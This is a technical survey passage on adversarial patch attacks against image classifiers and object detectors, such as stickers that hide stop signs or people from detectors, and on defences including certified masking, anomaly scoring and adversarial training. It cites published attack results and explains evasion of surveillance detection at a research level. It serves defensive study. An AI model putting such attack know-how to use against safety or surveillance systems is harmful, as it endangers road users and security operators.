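# Detecting adversarial patches with generative and outlier models, compared with adversarial training

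## What an adversarial patch is and how a defence can respond

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image, often a printed sticker, whose pixels an attacker has chosen to cause a computer vision model to make a mistake. The model may be an image classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture, or an object detector, which draws a labelled box around each object it finds. Anyone who can print the patch and place it in the scene can carry out the attack, without access to the camera or the software behind it.

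There are two main kinds of defence. Some defences build a statistical model of what normal images or objects look like and treat the patch as the part that does not fit. Others train the vision model on patched images until it resists them, which is called adversarial training. The two need to be compared carefully because the first often produces an alarm and the second produces a label, and a good score at detecting patches does not translate directly into a good score at labelling images.

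### Strong pixels in a small area

Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, and Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Lag, RAG*, write the attack in the same way. Take an image $x$, a patch $P$ and a mask $M$, which is a grid the size of the image with 1 wherever the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. The attacked image is

$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot P$$

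where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the mask the original pixels come through untouched. Inside it the patch replaces them completely, so a defence that wants to repaint the area has to guess what lay underneath.

The older and more heavily studied attack adds a small perturbation $\delta$ to the whole picture, $x' = x + \delta$, under a limit such as $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$ for every pixel $i$. When $\varepsilon$ is 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a person comparing the two pictures would normally notice no difference. The patch formula has no such limit. As Kazoom and colleagues point out, the mask alone defines the threat, and a pixel inside it may change from black to white. Such large changes make the patch visible, which gives a defence something to look for.

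### The first patches

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the attack in *Adversarial Patch*. They used gradient descent to adjust a patch so that it raised the probability of one chosen label, averaged over random photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, and then printed it as a sticker. A standard classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the sticker was also on the table, it chose "toaster" with 99% confidence. A month later, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) showed in *LaVAN* that the patch can be small. Theirs covered 42 by 42 pixels of a 299 by 299 image, about 2% of the area, and was placed near a corner, where it was unlikely to touch the main object.

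The two papers differ on why this works. Brown and colleagues argue that a classifier that must give one label to a scene containing several items learns to pick the most salient one, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. Karmon and colleagues computed which pixels would have to change to undo the error, and found that, by this measure, the patch was often only modestly responsible and in some cases hardly at all. If they are right, a patch detector that looks only for the most influential pixels could miss some patches.

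### One image or any image, screen or street

Karmon and colleagues' first patches each worked on a single image at a single position, and shifting one by one pixel restored the original label. When they instead used a new image and position at every training step, they got universal patches, which an attacker can reuse on images not used in training. When restricted to legal pixel values, these patches made the target class the top prediction in 74.1% of attempts on 100 new images. Karmon and colleagues interpret Brown's results as showing that a universal, printable patch has to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time against a known model, and about 35% if it is also disguised.

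A digital attacker edits the image file, but a printed patch has to work at different distances and angles and in different light, even though printers cannot reproduce every colour. The best-known demonstration, which this report uses as its running example, is a stop sign with stickers on it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) optimised a few black and white rectangles over many photographs of the sign, penalising colours that do not print well. They then stuck the rectangles, which could pass for graffiti, on a real stop sign. The road-sign classifier mistook it for another sign, such as a 45 mph speed limit, in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

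That classifier received a picture already cropped to the sign. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the same group's signs did not fool YOLO and Faster R-CNN, two standard object detectors, which have to locate the sign at any size and position. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues adapted the attack to YOLO. The version they attacked divides an image into 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes in each, 1,805 in all, so they changed the objective to minimise the highest stop-sign probability in any box. With the new stickers, YOLO missed the sign in 63.5% of outdoor frames.

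This is a hiding attack, in which the object detector does not report an object that is there. Patches can also hide people. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) considers an intruder who defeats the person detection in a building's security system, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists many later attacks on person detection that use clothing. The patch does not have to touch what it hides. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a patch that can be placed anywhere in the picture to make the object detector miss everything else in it.

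The opposite attack makes a detector report an object that isn't there. In the same 2018 paper, Eykholt and colleagues made stickers that YOLO detected as stop signs. They called those results preliminary, but noted that enough false signs could amount to a denial-of-service attack on a sign-reading system.

In a moving car, hiding a real sign is much harder than making the car detect one that isn't there. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unseen models. Part of the reason seems to be that most of the cars store the signs they detect. In three of the four, a sign that had been in view for only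 a second stayed registered until the car passed its position. A hiding attack therefore has to work throughout the approach, while an invented sign needs to be detected only once. The success rates measured on academic models thus overstate the present danger to cars on sale, although one of the four cars failed to report the stop sign in every run of two of the attacks.

### What the attacker knows

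Attack results are hard to interpret without knowing what access the attacker had. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images to the model and read its answers, but can still use them to search for an effective patch. Texture PatchAttack does this by using reinforcement learning to choose a texture and a position, while Sparse-RS tries random changes and keeps those that help. A black-box attacker who cannot submit queries can train the patch on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target, which is how Wang's group attacked the cars.

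In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and its parameters. The attacker can then use the gradient to find which small change to each pixel of the patch most harms the model's prediction, which makes the search for an effective patch much faster.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence as well. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of it. For the stop sign, this means a sticker that changes the label and keeps the patch detector's score below the alarm threshold. Papers differ on whether a white-box attacker also knows the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) counts the defence as part of what a white-box attacker knows. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues,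 2025) calls a patch white-box if it was trained on the object detector under attack, and tests adaptive attacks separately. The second, narrower usage is more convenient here because many patch defences have been tested against a white-box attack but not an adaptive one.

Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender should always assume an adaptive attacker. They base this on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system must stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. A defence may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image, but it cannot rely on its design staying unknown. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) adds that any defence should trivially detect attacks by someone unaware that it exists, so passing that test shows very little.

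### Flagging, removal and robust classification

Suppose a car's camera picks up the stop sign with the sticker on it. There are three things a defence can do.

The defence can flag the image, which means raising an alarm and withholding the label. The car's software then receives a warning that something is wrong with the sign but no label to identify it, so some other part of the system has to decide whether to brake.

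A defence can try to remove the patch by finding it, covering, blurring or repainting that area, and passing the cleaned image to the classifier. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) lists examples such as Segment and Complete, which detects and removes the patch, and PatchZero, which sets the patch's pixels to zero. Removal goes wrong if the defence covers the wrong area, or if the right area held letters that mattered for the classification.

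A defence can instead aim at robust classification, which means it outputs "stop" with the sticker still on the sign and does not have to report that a patch is there.

Most of the flagging and removal methods covered here use a generative model. The model learns from a large set of examples how images, or the numerical features that a network extracts from them, are distributed. It can then score how probable a new input is, and this score is called the likelihood. A clean stop sign should get a high likelihood, and adding a block of unfamiliar texture should lower it, at least where the texture is. Many generative models used for this purpose reproduce the input instead of giving an explicit probability. The defence then measures the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the input and the copy, assuming that a model of normal images will copy a patch badly. An outlier is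 an input, or a part of one, that the model of normal data accounts for poorly. Every such method needs a threshold for how poor the fit must be to count as an outlier, and rare but innocent things, such as a bird on the sign, may exceed it.

Adversarial training trains the classifier on patched images and needs no model of normal images. At each step, the trainer generates patches to attack the current classifier, then updates it to reduce its errors on the patched images, using their correct labels. Mathematically, this minimises, over the classifier's parameters, the maximum loss that a patch can cause. The result is an ordinary classifier that runs as fast as before but cannot report an attack.

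### The measures

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on images without a patch, and it shows how much the defence harms normal performance. The attack success rate is the share of correctly handled inputs that the attack turns into errors. Papers on printed attacks often count video frames instead. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), for example, divides the number of frames in which the attack fools the object detector by the total number of frames. Attacks with the same per-frame success rate can affect a car differently. Wang and colleagues illustrate a case in which hiding a sign and inventing one each succeed in 50% of frames, but in a car that stores the signs it detects, the hiding attack fails completely and the invented sign is always accepted.

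A defence that flags patched images is measured by two rates. The detection rate is the share of patched images that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean images that do. Both are needed, because a detector that flags every image has a detection rate of 100%. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) quotes results as pairs of this kind, such as a defence for images of handwritten digits that misses at most 5% of attacks while rejecting up to 20% of clean inputs. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both rates. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold, and a better detector has a curve closer to the corner where the detection rate is 100% and the false alarm rate is zero.

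The standard measure for object detectors is average precision (AP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and AP averages precision over all levels of recall. In "AP@0.5", a box is correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5.

Overlap also serves to judge how well a defence has located a patch. It is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the area that they cover together:

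$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of patch pixels that the defence found, $FP$ the number of clean pixels that it marked by mistake, and $FN$ the number of patch pixels that it missed. If the patch is a square of 50 by 50 pixels and the defence marks a square of 60 by 60 around it, the overlap is 2,500 / 3,600, or 0.69, even though the defence has covered the whole patch. This is one reason overlap can be a misleading measure of protection. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, NAPGuard, which trains a detection model to find patches, located them best by a wide margin, but NutNet, which uses a generative model, had the lowest attack success rate with only average overlap.

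### A patch as the hardest kind of occlusion

Objects in photographs are often partly hidden, and computer vision researchers had studied this problem long before adversarial patches existed. *Robustness Out of the Box* (Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) connects the two by describing a patch as a "maximally difficult" occluder. It blocks part of the object, as a branch might block a sign, but its position and texture have been optimised to fool the model.

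A model can use two descriptions of each location in the image, one of what a stop sign looks like there and one of what miscellaneous other things look like. Where the second description fits better, the model treats the location as occluded and leaves it out of the decision. The occlusion score is the margin by which the second description fits better. When a sticker is handled this way, the classifier loses only the evidence underneath it. A map of the scores also shows where the sticker is, so the same mechanism could be used both to classify robustly and to flag patches. It needs no examples of attacks. Adversarial training, by contrast, depends on a network learning to ignore patches from the examples it sees in training. Cosgrove and colleagues doubt that it can see enough of them, because an attacker can combine so many textures and positions.

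The argument is weaker for a sticker than for a branch, because an attacker can choose the sticker's texture. The attacker can look for a sticker whose features fit the first account, that of a real sign, better than the account of miscellaneous things, and preferably fit a different kind of sign, such as a speed limit. The model would then count the sticker as evidence for the wrong sign instead of leaving it out.

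## Choosing between flagging, removing and classifying through a patch

Flagging a patched image is useful only if there is a fallback. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checkpoint that uses image recognition on faces and objects. Staff can inspect whatever raises an alarm and let the rest pass with little scrutiny. A false alarm there takes up a few minutes of someone's time. A car approaching the stop sign has only seconds, and the alarm helps only if the car can, for example, consult a stored map or slow down until it gets a better view. Without such a fallback, withholding the label is nearly as bad as getting it wrong.

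Suppose an alarm does harm $A$, whether or not there is a patch, and a wrong label does harm $W$. If the label has a probability $p$ of being wrong, the owner should prefer the alarm when $pW > A$. At a checkpoint where letting an impostor through is 1,000 times as bad as a needless inspection, it makes sense to flag anyone whose label has more than a 0.1% chance of being wrong. In the car with no fallback, $A$ is about as large as $W$, so the system does best by giving its most probable label.

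### How an attacker can exploit alarms and masks

The harms above come from accidental alarms, but an attacker can also cause alarms on purpose. A sticker can set off a patch detector just by looking like a patch, even if it doesn't fool the classifier. *PatchCleanser* (2021) criticises Minority Reports, an earlier defence that flags patched images, because an attacker can force it to abstain every time. If a car brakes at every alarm, a few stickers can hold up traffic. If a checkpoint sends every flagged person to a guard, a group of people wearing patches can overwhelm the guards and stop everyone else from getting through.

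A system that always gives a label cannot be shut down in this way, but it gives no warning when it is wrong. Whether a shutdown or an unflagged error is worse depends on the setting. Zhou and colleagues argue that operators of safety-critical systems usually accept interruptions for safety, and cite nuclear power plants that stop for maintenance. That argument applies better to a locked door than to a car in traffic, where stopping is dangerous.

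Removal also gives a label, but it fails if the sticker covers the part of the object that matters, such as the word on the sign. A false alarm can do the same damage to a clean image if it marks the object itself. Zhou and colleagues show a 50 km/h speed-limit sign that their classifier labels correctly. When they mask part of the picture, the classifier still outputs 50 for many mask positions but 100 for others. A removal defence that put its mask in a position that gives 100 would cause a dangerous error with no attacker involved.

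This happens more often as the masked area grows. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the masks in a defence for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They counted about 76% of the images as protected with masks 40 pixels wide, but 62% with masks 120 pixels wide, which cover more than a quarter of a 224-by-224-pixel image.

### How many alarms are real

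Attacks are probably rare, so most of a patch detector's alarms can be false even if it makes few errors. Suppose that 1 image in 10,000 carries an adversarial patch, and that the detector catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean images. Out of a million images, 100 carry a patch, and 95 of those set off the alarm. The other 999,900 are clean, and 1% of them, or 9,999, set it off too. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real.

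In general, if $\pi$ is the share of images that carry a patch, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

A better detection rate hardly helps. Even if the patch detector caught all 100 attacks, only 0.99% of alarms would be real. The false alarm rate matters much more. If the detector catches 95 attacks, half of its alarms will be real only if it raises just 95 false ones among the 999,900 clean images. That is a false alarm rate of 0.0095%, or about 1 in 10,500, roughly a hundredth of the 1% in the example.

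A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces a million images in a little over nine hours, so 9,999 false alarms would average one every 3.3 seconds. They would cluster, since neighbouring frames show the same objects. The owner could filter out momentary glitches by waiting for several flagged frames in a row before acting, but a harmless sticker or a bird on the sign would keep setting off the alarm while it was in view.

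A patch detector with these rates raises about 106 alarms for every attack it catches. If every attack it catches would have produced a wrong label, flagging is still worthwhile when a wrong label does more than 106 times as much harm as an alarm. That may well be true at a checkpoint but is doubtful in a car.

The result also depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 1 image in 100 carries a patch, 49% of a patch detector's alarms are real. In a test set where half the images carry patches, 99% of the same detector's alarms are real. A detector that looks very precise in a balanced test can therefore raise mostly false alarms in use, if attacks are rare there.

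### Robust detection implies robust classification

Florian Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that raising an alarm is easier than giving the right label by only a factor of two in the strength of the attack, even though the system only has to detect that something is wrong. The theorem applies to classifiers that can also reject an image, and to any measure of distance between images that is a metric. Among other things, a metric must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that the direct distance between two images is never longer than a detour through a third.

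Tramèr calls such a system robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and if it either correctly labels or rejects every image within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. The first condition excludes systems that reject everything.

From this system he builds a classifier that never rejects. Suppose an attacker has changed $x$ into $\hat{x}$, at a distance of at most $\epsilon/2$. The new classifier runs the original system on $\hat{x}$ and, if the system accepts, outputs its label. If the system rejects, the classifier searches all the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ until it finds one that the system accepts, and outputs the system's label for that image.

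The search always finds something, because the clean image $x$ is itself within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, and the system accepts it. The search may of course find some other image $x'$ first. But by the triangle inequality,

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

and within $\epsilon$ of $x$, the system either gives the right label or rejects. Since it accepted $x'$, the label is right. The same reasoning covers the case where the system accepts $\hat{x}$ straight away. So a system that detects attacks up to $\epsilon$ yields a classifier that labels images correctly under attacks up to $\epsilon/2$. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

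The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector by rejecting any image that has a neighbour within $\epsilon/2$ that the classifier labels differently. If an attacked image lies within $\epsilon$ of the clean one, an image halfway between them is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels the halfway image correctly, so if it mislabels the attacked image, the two labels differ and the detector rejects the attacked image. The detector also rejects every clean image on which the classifier is not robust at $\epsilon/2$.

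### What the theorem says about published claims

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detection defences. He compared each claimed result at $\epsilon$ with the best robust classifiers at $\epsilon/2$, most of which came from adversarial training. One defence for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was claimed to miss at most 19% of attacks of size 4 while rejecting at most 20% of clean images, with an ordinary error rate of 5%. Even if these errors never overlapped, the system would be robust on at least 56% of images. The theorem then implies that some classifier is robust on 56% of images at size 2, but the best one known reached 10%.

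In 12 of the 14 cases, the claim implied a classifier far better than any known. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the defences had never been tested against an adaptive attack, and that the rest had probably been tested only against weak ones. The defence with a claimed 56% on CIFAR-10 was also claimed to resist changes of size 8.9 to images of handwritten digits. This is more than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker allowed changes that large could turn one into the other.

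A claim of strong detection therefore deserves as much scepticism as a claim of strong classification at half the attack size. The claim could still be true, because the classifier in the proof is impractical. It has to search all the images near $\hat{x}$, an optimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve reliably for a neural network. Robust classifiers might be much easier to build with unlimited computation. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely, since the obstacle seems to be a shortage of data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but its accuracy is lower on new ones.

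For defenses with proven robustness, the results closely match the factor of two. The best certified classifier in his comparison was provably robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at $\epsilon = 4/255$, and a certified detector was provably robust on 37% at $8/255$. When both attack sizes are doubled, the figures are 33% for classification and 32% for detection.

### A version for patches

Tramèr left patches as an open question. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjacent pixels it covers, but this measure is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. If an attacker puts a small patch in one corner of an image and a defender then edits a small square in the opposite corner, no single small patch could produce the combined change. The proof relies on the triangle inequality, so it does not apply to patches measured this way.

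The argument also works if distance is measured in patches. For a fixed patch size, say 50 by 50 pixels, the distance between two images is the smallest number of squares of that size needed to cover every pixel where they differ. This is a metric because the squares that cover the differences between images A and B, together with those that cover the differences between B and C, cover every difference between A and C. Tramèr's paper does not include the patch version, but that version follows in a few steps.

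A system that detects any two patches can be turned into a classifier that labels pictures correctly despite any one patch. Suppose the system labels a clean picture of a stop sign correctly and, with any two patches on the picture, either gives the right label or raises an alarm. If it raises an alarm on a picture with one sticker, the classifier tries every possible content for every 50 by 50 square until the system accepts an edited version. The search always succeeds because one of the edits restores the original pixels under the sticker. Every other candidate differs from the clean picture in at most two squares, the sticker and the edit, so any label the system gives without an alarm is correct. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the central step of this argument for a different purpose: the one-patch edits of a patched image include the clean image and may be up to two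 patches away from it.

The search is infeasible in practice because a colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 values with 256 possibilities each, which gives about $10^{18{,}000}$ different patches for every position. A defender could use gradients to look for an edit that the system accepts, but an adaptive attacker would do the same calculation to avoid detection. Finding an accepted picture with the wrong label would disprove the claim that the system detects two patches.

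The argument mostly does not apply to a patch detector that faces only one patch at a time, because the detector's claim does not cover candidates with two altered squares. The exception is when the patch can only be in one known place. All the edits then stay within the same square, so a system that detects any patch there also yields a classifier that is correct under any patch there. The argument needs a detector that handles two patches only when the location of the patch is unknown.

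### Certified detection

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can defeat it on a given image, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The limits usually allow one square patch, up to a certain size, anywhere in the image. According to Zheng and colleagues, the main restriction of these defences is that the defender must set the size and number of patches in advance.

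Nearly all certified detection works by covering parts of the image. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) demonstrates this on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits with 5-by-5 patches. The defence slides a blank 7-by-7 square over the image one pixel at a time, which gives 22 by 22 positions, and records the classifier's prediction at each. Unless the patch is near an edge, nine neighbouring positions cover it completely, and the attacker has no influence on the predictions there. If the attack has changed the prediction everywhere else, these nine form a small cluster with a different label in common. The difficulty is telling such a cluster from the ordinary mistakes the classifier makes when the square hides an important part of the digit.

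The simplest rule is to raise an alarm whenever any masked version of the image gets a different label from the unmasked one. Suppose the classifier labels a clean stop sign correctly under every mask, and an attacker adds a patch that changes the label to "speed limit". One of the masks covers the whole patch. Under that mask the attacked and clean pictures are identical, so the classifier still labels the sign "stop", and the mismatch with the unmasked label raises an alarm. This holds whatever the attacker prints on the patch, so the image is certified, meaning that every patched version of it with a wrong label will set off the alarm. If any mask changes the label of the clean image, the proof fails and the clean image sets off a false alarm.

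*PatchGuard++* (2021) masks features inside the network instead of pixels. As Chattopadhyay and colleagues explain, each feature depends on only a small part of the image, so a patch can affect only a few of them. The method masks groups of features and checks whether the resulting predictions disagree. To reduce false alarms, it ignores a disagreement unless the classifier's confidence in the masked prediction is above a threshold $\tau$. However, it can certify an image only if every masked prediction is correct and has confidence above $\tau$.

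HiCert, the defence that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead treats low confidence as a reason to raise an alarm. It certifies an image even if some masks lead to a wrong label, as long as the classifier's confidence in each of those wrong labels is below $\tau$. When classifying an image, HiCert raises an alarm if any masked prediction disagrees with the unmasked one or has a confidence below $\tau$. An attacker can place the patch under a mask that led to a wrong label on the clean image, and make all the predictions agree on that label. But that mask hides the patch, so its prediction has the same low confidence as on the clean image, and HiCert raises an alarm.

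Zhou and colleagues compared the three rules on the same classifier, using ImageNet and a 32-by-32-pixel patch that covers about 2% of the image. The classifier labels 82.5% of the clean images correctly. In the table, the certified share includes only correctly labelled images, and the last column also excludes images that set off a false alarm when clean.

| Rule | Certified, % of all images | False alarms, % of correctly labelled clean images | Certified and no alarm when clean, % of all images |
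|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++ rule, $\tau = 0.8$ | 42.4 | 0.7 | 42.4 |
| PatchGuard++ rule, $\tau = 0.5$ | 61.4 | 5.6 | 61.4 |
| Any disagreement | 69.3 | 16.0 | 69.3 |
| HiCert, $\tau = 0.5$ | 77.9 | 25.6 | 61.4 |
| HiCert, $\tau = 0.8$ | 82.0 | 48.6 | 42.4 |

HiCert's 82.0% is nearly as high as the classifier's clean accuracy, but at that setting almost half of the correctly labelled clean images set off an alarm. Tramèr's definition of robustness counts a rejected clean image as a failure, and by that definition HiCert protects 42.4% of images, fewer than the simplest rule. The extra alarms do help against another attack, in which the attacker takes an image that the classifier already mislabels and adds a patch that keeps the wrong label but prevents the alarm. With $\tau = 0.8$, HiCert is certified against this attack for 67.6% of the mislabelled images, while the simplest rule is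 certified for none of them.

These false alarm rates are far above the 1% in the earlier example. With the simplest rule, a million ImageNet-like images would give about 132,000 alarms on clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly, compared with at most 100 real ones. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) identifies frequent use of the fallback as the weakness of certified detection. Certified detection might still appeal to the owner of a checkpoint who would otherwise inspect everyone. It would be useless for a car unless traffic signs were much easier to classify under masks, and the evidence for that is only slightly encouraging. On a set of German traffic signs, the simplest rule certifies 74.3% of images for a 2% patch, while the classifier labels 97.5% correctly.

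The certificates do not seem overly cautious. When Zhou and colleagues attacked with a 32-pixel patch, they evaded the simplest rule on almost all the ImageNet images that it could not certify.

### Certified recovery

Certified recovery guarantees the correct label rather than an alarm. PatchCleanser does this with two rounds of masking. It first covers the image with each mask in turn and, if all the predictions agree, outputs that label. If some disagree, it takes each masked image that produced a minority label and adds every possible second mask. If the prediction stays the same under all of these, PatchCleanser outputs that minority label. Otherwise, it outputs the majority label.

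The guarantee holds for every clean image whose label stays correct under any pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch to such an image, one of the first-round masks covers it. The classifier then gives the true label, and no second mask changes it, so the true label passes the test. If a first mask misses the patch and leaves a wrong label, one of the second masks covers the patch. The image is then identical to the clean image under the same two masks, so the classifier returns the true label and the wrong label fails the test, whatever is printed on the patch.

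Masking defences are closely related to the patch version of Tramèr's theorem. To detect an attacker who may use two patches, a masking defence needs a pair of masks to cover both, so it requires the clean image to keep its label under every pair of masks. PatchCleanser requires the same to recover the label from one patch. As in the theorem, detecting two patches corresponds to classifying through one, but here the classifier is practical because the defence leaves a square blank instead of trying every possible content for it.

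The second round takes extra time. According to *PatchCURE* (2023), masks that move $s$ pixels at a time must be at least $p + s - 1$ pixels wide to cover every patch of width $p$. For the digits with 5-pixel patches, 7-pixel masks can move 3 pixels at a time, which reduces the number of positions from 484 to 64. Checking whether an image is certified then takes 64 classifier runs with one mask and 2,016 with two. In use, a clean image usually needs only the first 64. Moving the masks further at each step would save more runs, but it would require larger masks, which hide more of the digit.

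### The two rates compared

Certified recovery requires the right label under every pair of masks, which is stricter than requiring it under every single mask, as certified detection does, so recovery should certify fewer images. *PatchCleanser* reports both for the same masks, with a patch of 2% on ImageNet. Minority Reports reached a certified detection rate of up to 74.3%, while PatchCleanser's certified recovery rate was about 60%. But Minority Reports can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and when both defences had a clean accuracy of about 84%, their certified rates were about the same. This suggests that the advantage of detection comes from tolerating more mistakes on clean images. An owner who cannot accept those mistakes can use recovery to get the right label, rather than only an alarm, at about the same certified rate.

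The gap looks much larger in *ViP* (Li, Zhang and Xie, 2022), which analysed detection and recovery in one framework. Later papers quote its results for a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet as 74.6% for detection and 41.4% for recovery. Much of this difference is due to ViP's recovery method, which classifies many heavily masked views and takes a vote. This lowers clean accuracy to 70.8%, compared with 83.7% for detection.

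Recovery rates reported in the last two years vary widely. MRCert reports that PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, had a certified recovery rate of 53.4% with a 32-pixel patch and a clean accuracy of 81.4%. CertMask, which uses a single round of masks, claims 75.5% for a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

CertMask's voting rule seems to leave a gap in its guarantee, so its figure of 75.5% may not show that recovery has caught up with detection. Its masks are arranged so that exactly six of them cover any patch. If the answers disagree, CertMask outputs a label that appears exactly six times, or the most common label if there is none. If a patch fools the classifier under all but one of the masks that miss it, the true label appears seven times, no label appears exactly six times, and CertMask outputs the wrong label because it is the most common.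 The paper's theorems concern how many masks it takes to cover a patch, and they do not exclude this case. The 75.5% is also close to the detection rates above, as one would expect if it counts the images whose label survives any single mask. Until someone checks the guarantee independently, the rates of 53% to 62% for double masking are a safer guide.

All of these rates are for clean test images with known labels. In a working system, any image that arrives may already carry a patch. Zhou and colleagues prove in *MRCert* that double masking cannot certify such an image. If the patch has changed the label, the mask that covers it produces a disagreement, so the image fails the certification test even when the defence recovers the right label.

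MRCert avoids this problem by using up to four masks at a time. If a clean image keeps its label under every combination of four masks, the system can recover and certify that label for any version of the image with one patch. Only 15.6% of ImageNet images meet this condition for a 32-pixel patch. Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 images with patches of that size, and the undefended classifier misclassified all of them. PatchCURE labelled 62.2% correctly but could not certify any, while MRCert labelled 49.0% correctly and certified 24.8%. An owner who wants the system to act only on certified labels would have to send the other three quarters of the images to a fallback, as with an alarm.

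## Scoring a whole image by likelihood or reconstruction error

Certified defences run the classifier on dozens or hundreds of masked copies of each picture. A method that needs less computation flags patched images by giving each picture a single score for how unusual it is. The defender trains a generative model on clean images, then uses it to score a second set of clean images not used in training. If false alarms on 5% of clean images are acceptable, the defender sets the threshold at the score that 5% of the second set exceed, and flags any later image that scores above it. The defender needs no examples of patches and doesn't have to change the classifier.

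The score can use the model's likelihood or its reconstruction error. The main difficulty with both is that a patch changes only a small part of the image.

### Likelihood in bits per dimension

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, which researchers call its dimensions. The probability $p(x)$ that a model gives to any particular image $x$ is extremely small, so they take its logarithm and divide by the number of dimensions $D$:

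$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

A lower value means a more probable image. The value is also the average number of bits that an ideal compression program built on the model would use to store each number in the image. Each number takes 8 bits without compression.

Two kinds of generative model can compute this exactly. An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, goes through the image in a fixed order and predicts each number from the ones before it. The log-likelihood of the image is the sum of the log-probabilities of these predictions:

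$$\log_2 p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

A normalizing flow, such as Glow, uses a reversible function $f$ to turn the image into another list of $D$ numbers, $z = f(x)$. Training adjusts $f$ until the lists for real images look like random draws from a simple bell curve, whose probabilities are easy to calculate. The formula then corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$:

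$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

Strictly speaking, a flow gives a probability density, but a defender can use it as a score in the same way.

### Why a small patch barely changes the score

Suppose a sticker covers 2% of a 224-by-224 picture of a stop sign, and each color value inside it takes 2 more bits to encode than the value it replaced. The sticker covers about 3,000 values, so it adds about 6,000 bits. Averaged over all 150,528 values in the picture, the increase is only 0.04 bits per dimension.

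A difference of 6,000 bits means that the model assigns the patched picture a probability $2^{6000}$ times lower than that of the same picture without the sticker. But the defender doesn't have the clean picture and can only compare the patched picture's score with the scores of other clean images, which differ from one another by much more than 0.04.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018), a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.386 bits per dimension on its training photographs and 3.464 on new ones of the same kind. The gap of 0.078 is almost twice the effect of the sticker, and single photographs vary far more than averages over thousands of them. These photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels, so the figures are a rough guide to larger images.

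Suppose the scores of clean images follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits per dimension, and the threshold is set for 5% false alarms. The sticker would then raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to 5.9%. The defender would catch half of the patched images only if each number in the sticker took 41 extra bits to encode, about five times what it takes to store the number uncompressed. A patch that covered 40% of the picture, at 2 extra bits per number, would set off the alarm about 48% of the time.

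### High likelihood does not mean normal

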